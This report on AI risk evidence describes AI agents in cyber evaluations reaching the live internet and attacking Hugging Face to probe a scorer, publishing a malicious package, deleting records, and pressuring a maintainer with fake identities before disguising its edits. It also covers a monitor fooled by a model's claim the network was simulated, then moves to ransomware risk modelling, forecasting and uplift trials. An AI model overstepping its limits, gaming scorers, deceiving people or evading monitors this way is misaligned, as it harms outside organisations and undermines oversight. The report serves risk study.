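In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities with a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but agents reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. It reports no effect on its own customers' data.

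OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

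The agents' instructions limited them to one intended method for each task, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. But an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited by the intended method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that this probably left errors and that they could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part.

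The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. It was 58% of those on the message board, more than 90% of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours beforehand, and between about 1% and 4% of all those launched, if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000. None of these figures is the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. The agents recruited one another, so the attack should be counted as one event rather than hundreds of independent ones.

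### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents across seven runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access on. The usual cyber safeguards were also off. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

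All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluation company Irregular wrote that later public disclosures about its test environment all referred to an issue that one of its customers had disclosed on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its first three incidents. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Counting each announcement as a separate event would therefore overstate the number of independent failures.

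### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the clearest count. In July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

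Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard formula (Wilson's) for the 95% interval around a proportion *p* from *n* runs is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.082 and *n* = 122, this gives 0.095 ± 0.050, or roughly 4% to 14%.

The interval accounts for chance but not for AISI's choice of models. Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%), and the tenth was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. If AISI had left Mythos 5 out, the overall rate would have been about 1%. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. If this made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 4% to 18%.

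### From 8% to ordinary use

The rate also depends heavily on what one divides by.

| Source | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned action | 122 runs of difficult hacking tasks | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, first scan | 6 runs with unauthorised access | About 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider scan | 7 runs with unauthorised access | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

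AISI counted a broader range of actions than Anthropic did, but that can't explain a gap of more than a millionfold. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone, while the agents in AISI's runs had both.

AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that trained models needed that instruction. These conditions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, since in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. But AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

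If the 8% applied to ordinary use, a million agent sessions a day would produce 80,000 with unsanctioned actions, which would be hard to miss. The true rate is almost certainly far lower. To estimate it, an analyst would have to multiply the share of sessions that put an agent in a similar position, the chance that it then misbehaves, and the chance that the safeguards fail. If one session in 100,000 puts an agent in that position and safeguards fail 10% of the time, AISI's 8% implies an incident about every 12 days at a million sessions a day. If one session in 1,000 does and safeguards fail half the time, there would be 40 incidents a day. The second estimate is 500 times the first entirely because of the assumed numbers, since both use the same measured 8%.

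There is a little evidence on safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers on the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. This result is encouraging but compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. A separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

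### Do these events answer the critics?

Nobody designed these situations to provoke an attack, which answers the criticism that models behave this way only in scenarios written to make them do so. The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is also weaker now that AISI and Anthropic have published their most alarming cases along with the totals those cases were drawn from.

Later evidence has supported the warning about attributing human traits to AI systems. In July, Anthropic said, based on Claude's chain of thought, that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it should not have inferred so much from the model's own statements. By then it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the network was real did not meaningfully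 change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. In reruns, it usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck. The reruns provided much more evidence than either transcript could alone.

The events also don't show scheming as Summerfield and colleagues define it. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Some agents did deceive people. In AISI's most serious case, someone publicly challenged the malicious code, and the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI judged that the agent did this to complete its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct "genie behavior", which fits a system that does what someone asked by means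 they would not have chosen.

Anthropic's pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, a kind of failure that critics of staged tests had not emphasised. The company had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

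### Frequency and severity

Before July 2026, an analyst whose risk assessment included an AI system attacking outsiders without being told to was assuming that this could happen outside a staged test. It has now been observed. How often it happens in deployment is still a matter of judgement. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published a rate, but Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI has seen no clear indication of it outside testing.

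The investigations so far provide little evidence about how severe such incidents could become. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but that question was outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face inquiry. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. AISI published an examination of Mythos 5's conduct on 23 October and had announced no second incident of its own by 26 October. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

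Newer models may misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the rate of severely harmful action fell from about 80% to about 30% in the two newer models. If the same drop occurred outside the simulation, expected harm in that situation would still rise if the average incident became more than 2.7 times as damaging. The incidents of 2026 led to stolen data, deleted records and time spent on repairs, but they do not show what a more capable model would do with the same access.

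## How is expert judgement turned into a risk estimate, and has it held up?

When trials and records don't provide a number that a risk assessment needs, someone has to estimate it. Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they needed the probability of a disaster that had never happened at an American power station.

### The nuclear precedent

American regulators originally argued that physical barriers would contain the radioactivity from even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed probabilities to argue that such accidents, though possible, were very unlikely.

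In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. One of its technical advisers had wondered whether they should start before they knew how to do it. The analysts had no meltdowns to count, so they divided a meltdown into smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed safety system to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could explain the failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the sequences that end in a meltdown gives the total chance of one. The study estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

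The study drew intense criticism. Reactors had not run for long, so the analysts had taken many failure rates from other industries or relied on judgement. Official reviewers approved of the method in 1978 but concluded that the analysts had greatly understated the uncertainty in their results. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators, so it was right about the kind of accident to expect. Its estimate of the frequency is harder to judge. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, and at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years,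 the chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5%.

Engineers gradually replaced the assumed failure rates with data from working plants. Suppose they started by assuming that a valve fails once in 1,000 uses, and gave that assumption as much weight as one observed failure in 1,000 uses. If plants then record four failures in 19,000 uses, the combined rate is five in 20,000, or one in 4,000, and the original assumption has little effect on it.

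They also learned from near misses. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the operators noticed in time. Since 1979 the Commission has run a programme that calculates how likely core damage was in such events, given what had already gone wrong. This lets engineers estimate the accident rate without waiting for accidents. If 500 reactor-years produce 20 near misses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.02, or one per 25,000 reactor-years.

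### Where AI differs

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations. All five fields combine estimates of probability with fixed guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers would struggle to give such guarantees because they train a model instead of designing its internal workings part by part. They have no blueprint from which to draw a complete fault tree.

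Data on AI also go out of date faster. A valve design can stay in service for decades, so its failures in one decade help predict those in the next, but AI developers replace their models within months. Unlike valve failures, attacks also change in response to safety measures, because attackers look for ways round them. If defenders block the most common route into a network, past success rates for that route are little help in predicting what attackers will do next.

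Near-miss analysis of AI incidents is possible in principle. The AISI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. To analyse this near miss as a nuclear engineer would, an analyst would need to know how likely a maintainer is to accept such code and how much damage it would do if accepted. Engineers at the Commission can take the equivalent numbers from records of how pumps and valves have performed, but the AI analyst would mostly have to guess.

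### A ransomware attack in numbers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has done the most detailed public work on adapting these methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a research workshop, lists SaferAI's papers among the few that have become the foundation of the field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

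They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then dropped the combinations that were unrealistic, redundant or unlikely to benefit much from AI. Because they chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, the nine scenarios can't show how much AI raises cyber risk overall. In the scenario they studied most closely, a gang of about ten professionals with around $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

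The four risk factors are those in the basic formula, with gangs as the actors. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide the probability of success into steps. Each step's probability is the chance that the gang completes it, given that it has completed the previous one.

They then estimated the baseline risk. There is no register of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues worked towards a number:

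- They assumed about 700 "affiliates", the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a supplier. They based this partly on the 193 that one supplier, LockBit, had at its peak.
- They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, and that 40% of those, or 80, attack companies of the right size.
- Published figures suggested that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, which left 32.
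- A survey suggested that 29% of attacks begin with a software vulnerability, which left about ten gangs.

Their range is one to 40 gangs. They estimated 200 attempts per gang per year, and multiplied nine uncertain steps to get the probability of success:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 6.4%.

A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery, so the baseline is

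10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues published their workings, so readers can check them. LockBit's record suggests about three successful attacks per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues count a whole gang of ten people as one affiliate, but when they estimated attempts from past attacks, they assumed three or four successes a year for each person. With a 10% chance of success, that gave 35 attempts a year per person and 350 per gang, which they reduced to 200 after considering how many attacks a gang that size could manage. If the whole gang has three or four successes a year, it makes about 35 attempts, and the baseline falls to about $18 million.

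Some evidence supports the higher figure. Two convicted LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. Murray and colleagues also scaled up their estimate of ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates, and got $600 million a year. This is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024, whereas the same calculation with 35 attempts would give only about $105 million. But they derived the 3,000 from the same assumed 700 affiliates, so the check is not fully independent.

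### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as risk indicators and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. They linked each risk factor to one of the two, but some of the links are weak. For example, they linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, though they acknowledged that probably neither benchmark has much to do with ransom size.

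The researchers then asked experts to turn scores into risk factors. A typical question was how likely a particular gang would be to get into a network if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each of these 50 cases, they had to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

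The experts followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop and then answered again. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot covering a single attack step, explains that the discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording rather than to produce agreement. Any differences that remain should then be real ones.

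Some answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. An expert who differs from the group ought to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

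This one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and had one human specialist look for implausible answers. When they tested the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, the probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower.

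### Combining the estimates

The last step is to combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which. In SaferAI's network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the risk factors, and from the risk factors to the total damage.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 rounds. In each round, it picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible annual damage. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's answers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's.

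The shape of each range matters as well as the best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With limits of one and 40 gangs and ten as the most likely number, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert narrows the limits to five and 15 but keeps ten as the most likely number, the mean drops to ten and the estimated risk falls by a quarter. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains why, in two of the nine scenarios (state espionage and ransomware against large companies), attackers with late-2025 AI came out as less dangerous than attackers without it.

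The table gives the most likely values of four factors in the small-company scenario. The baseline comes from the workings above. The other two columns come from the simulated experts, because the paper shows the human experts' results only in charts.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code there | 50% | 61% | 60% |
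| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

None of these changes is large, and in the second row the better AI is slightly less useful, which is implausible and probably noise. The uncertainty is much larger than the changes. With late-2025 AI, the 90% range for total damage runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The nine human experts also expected AI to increase total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in places over ten times as much. An analyst could therefore conclude that AI had little effect on risk or a large one, depending on which group they relied on.

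The middle column is also out of date. It is for a model that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, but OpenAI's newest models have since solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

### What the model leaves out

Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures directly for decisions. They assume attackers have full access to a model's abilities, which makes the estimates too high if safeguards work. They also assume defenders don't respond. If companies used AI to fix their software faster, the real figures would be lower, but Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

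Treating the factors as independent usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose AI hacking tools are equally likely to turn out easy or hard to use. If they are easy, a gang makes 300 attempts a year and 12% succeed. If they are hard, it makes 100 attempts and 4% succeed. The average is (36 + 4)/2 = 20 successes a year. A model that averages the two factors separately gets 200 attempts at 8%, or 16 successes, because it ignores that both factors rise together.

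SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents, although it considers this essential. Testing them would be difficult, partly because records of attacks are incomplete. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates at least make a model's failures visible. For example, if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong.

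Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks SaferAI's method puts the effort in the wrong place. He would instead show experts a new model, tell them everything known about it and ask how much damage they expect each year. In his view, detailed calculation contributes much more to a risk estimate in nuclear power than in cybersecurity, where multiplying the number of gangs by the number of attempts and the damage adds little.

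Roger's main objection is that a detailed model can omit the considerations that matter most. If ransomware becomes more profitable, far more criminals may take it up. If losses become painful, companies will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and attackers may run out of easy targets. If AI doubles the gangs' chance of success and the extra profit triples the number of gangs, damage rises sixfold, or threefold if better defences then halve the chance of success. By comparison, raising the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 77%, as in the table, increases damage by less than a third. Experts may allow for some of this when they estimate the number of gangs, but the model doesn't ensure that they do so consistently.

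SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. It cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which dividing a question into parts improved people's estimates, but admitted that these may not apply to AI. SaferAI also argued that if experts give only a total, each may be imagining a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they really disagree. A total also doesn't show which step of an attack defenders should focus on. SaferAI could model the links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and might do it badly.

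Roger was not persuaded by the point about agreement. He argued that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and using the designer's answer in the model hides that disagreement. SaferAI accepted that its static picture of attackers and defenders is probably the biggest weakness, but doubted that asking experts directly would solve it. It would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has lacked the time and money.

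The detailed model seems more useful for deciding where to spend money on defence, since a single total doesn't show where the money would help most. Roger's objection is stronger when deciding whether the total risk is acceptable, because an important omission can make the total wrong however carefully the individual steps are estimated. A fair test would be to ask one group of experts directly for next year's ransomware losses, build a detailed model from another group's answers, and see which estimate came closer to the actual losses.

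### Harms that nobody has imagined

Neither approach helps much with an attack nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the districts downwind, so an insurer could look up which of the affected buildings it covered.

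Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events leave out the last two. Once a writer has described a previously unimagined event in a story, an underwriter can estimate its risk. The writers and underwriters work in separate teams so that the writers don't limit themselves to events that are easy to estimate. A detailed story can also lower an estimate by showing that the event would require several unlikely things to happen at once.

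SaferAI mostly considers attacks with historical precedents, so its baselines rest on more data, but it acknowledges that its method can't cover entirely new attacks. "Dark Speculation" covers more possibilities with less data about each. Carpenter and colleagues support its method with a mathematical model rather than a trial, and pricing an unprecedented AI disaster still depends on the underwriter's judgement.

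### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

All these methods depend on experts being good at estimating things they haven't seen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested this while Active Site's laboratory trial was under way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

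| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 were biosecurity experts, whose forecasts fell between those of the two groups shown. Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups and how much AI would help. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the virologists know the work best. Perhaps people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn. However, the forecaster groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

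Which group forecast better also depends on what an analyst needs. The virologists badly overestimated the success rates with and without AI, but the ratio of their two medians was 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters' ratio was 2. The superforecasters were the better source for a baseline success rate, but the virologists might have been better for the proportional effect of AI. The virologists' close match could easily be luck, since the trial's interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35.

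Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Forecasters who had predicted the trial well gave similar answers to everyone else, so the disagreement about outbreaks had little to do with how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

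Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing that AI had produced no measurable gain in the trial. Forecasters had expected it to more than double the success rate. Even so, only 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, while 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Their answers about future trials help to explain why. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 5% of the internet group succeed. If 5% of the AI group also succeeded, the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, a fivefold uplift, it was 0.7%, slightly more than double. If 50% did, it was 1.3%. A simple formula fits these numbers quite well:

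outbreak risk = 0.2% + 0.02% × (percentage of the AI group who succeed).

This gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. The forecasters answered as if about two-thirds of the 0.3% were unrelated to novices and AI. That is reasonable, since the definition includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. These are group medians, so perhaps no individual forecaster holds this view.

For a fivefold uplift, the basic formula would have multiplied the risk by five. Forecasters who considered the whole question expected the risk only to double, because they allowed for outbreaks that AI help for novices doesn't affect. This supports Roger's argument for asking direct questions, although nobody has shown that the doubling is right, and a modeller could get the same effect by treating novices, experts and accidents separately.

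The forecasters also came to agree much more closely about future trials. The middle half of them expected 6% to 7.5% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 8% to 15% in a 2030 repeat. But their agreement doesn't make the forecast precise. In a group of 77, only one result, exactly five successes, falls between 6% and 7.5%, and a repeat would produce it less than one time in five even if the true rate were 7%.

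### A milestone five years early

In the institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most experts erred in the other direction by underestimating AI progress. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Experts said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of practical laboratory problems. Most of them didn't expect this until after 2030. According to results from SecureBio, which helped create the test, OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the institute published the survey.

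Experts' forecasts of when models would acquire the knowledge needed for the written test were therefore at least five years too late, while forecasters in the other survey overestimated how much the models of mid-2025, including o3, would help a novice in a laboratory. The first error makes a risk estimate too low and the second makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Adjusting every expert estimate in the same direction would reduce one error but increase the other.

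The experts had also said that the risk would be five times as high once AI reached this milestone. AI had already reached it when the institute asked about outbreaks in its survey on Active Site's trial, but the median answer was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests caution about plans that depend on what experts say they would believe if a model passed some future test.

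Both checks were possible because the forecasts concerned a trial and a test score, and results for these are available within months. Nobody can check the outbreak estimates as quickly, because outbreaks are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor described the difficulty this creates.

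## Why is good evidence hard to collect while models keep changing?

Forecasters could check their guesses about how novices would perform in a laboratory only because Active Site had run the trial. Few such trials exist, and the people who run them face problems that medical researchers seldom meet. AI models can change during a trial, while a drug stays the same, and participants in the control group may get AI help through a search engine.

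In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, six on biology and the rest on subjects such as cybersecurity, software and medicine. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Two of the paper's ten researchers had worked on Active Site's trial, so their findings aren't independent of that experience.

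The median study had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, and about half of them succeeding without AI, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 22 percentage points and will often miss smaller gains.

Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties into nine challenges. Six arise because something researchers need to hold constant changes: the AI, the comparison group, the participants' skills and expectations, or the world the results apply to. The other three would remain even if AI progress stopped: real attackers won't take part, each trial covers few paths to harm, and many details stay secret.

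### The AI changes during the trial

Paskov and colleagues rate only one of the nine challenges as specific to language models, which is that the treatment can change during an experiment without anyone telling the researchers. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, safety filters, hidden instructions and attached tools, and the provider can alter any of these overnight.

One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study with publicly available models that could run code and install programming tools. Later, one of these models began refusing many more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If this had happened halfway through a three-month study, they might have mistaken the provider's tighter filter for evidence that AI was little help to attackers.

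If a model is updated during a study and everyone in the AI group gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the average effect of two versions. If some participants get the new version before others, the researchers can't easily separate differences between people from differences between versions.

The model changes in Active Site's trial were at least visible. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, in time for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. If GPT-5 had doubled productivity in each of those 12 sessions, average productivity over the whole trial would have risen by only 12/39, or 31%.

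*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that providers keep one version of a model available for the whole study, so that the model doesn't change partway through. This makes the results clearer, but attackers can use the newest models, and the version being tested is already becoming outdated. Once the provider withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the study, and other researchers can only examine the saved prompts and logs.

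### The comparison changes too

The control group is supposed to show what people would do without AI, but "without AI" is becoming hard to define. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, along with every chatbot they knew of, on the laptops and phones they supplied. This made the comparison cleaner, but it meant the control group used a version of the internet that is disappearing outside the laboratory.

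Some developers give the control group AI as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One group used the company's new Beam model, and the other used Kimi K3, another developer's model. The trial was small, and Reflection acknowledges that its results were not statistically significant.

Even a large trial of this kind would measure something different from Active Site's trial. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 20% with an existing model and 22% with a new one. The success rate with the new model is 4.4 times the rate with the internet alone, but only 1.1 times the rate with the existing model. The first ratio is relevant to how much danger AI has added in total, and the second to whether releasing one more model makes things worse.

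Participants may also break the rules. One interviewee expected more cheating than in drug trials, because control patients usually can't get the drug, while anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it and benefit fully. The control group's success rate becomes

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%,

and the measured gain shrinks from ten points to seven. Researchers would need about twice as many participants to detect it, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gain (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

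People can also pass on what they learned from AI to friends in the control group, which is a particular problem in classrooms and offices. Hong and colleagues put their two groups in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging. These precautions made the study less realistic, since a real group of attackers would talk to one another.

### METR's missing developers

A control group can also fail because people refuse to join it, as METR found when it tried to repeat a trial with programmers. METR studies programmers partly because AI that speeds up software work might also speed up AI research, which is one of the three common threat models.

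The first trial ran from February to June 2025. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which quotes the abstract, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI was now helping. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of the change in working time when developers could use AI:

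| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but both confidence intervals for the second trial include no effect. The larger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

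One developer in METR's trial admitted to not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10%.

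Other problems appeared after the work started. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others wrote better code or more documentation in one condition than in the other, so the hours recorded in the two conditions weren't spent on equivalent work.

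METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much AI helped these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, explores how large the error could be. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. However, any such correction depends on a guess about the tasks missing from the data.

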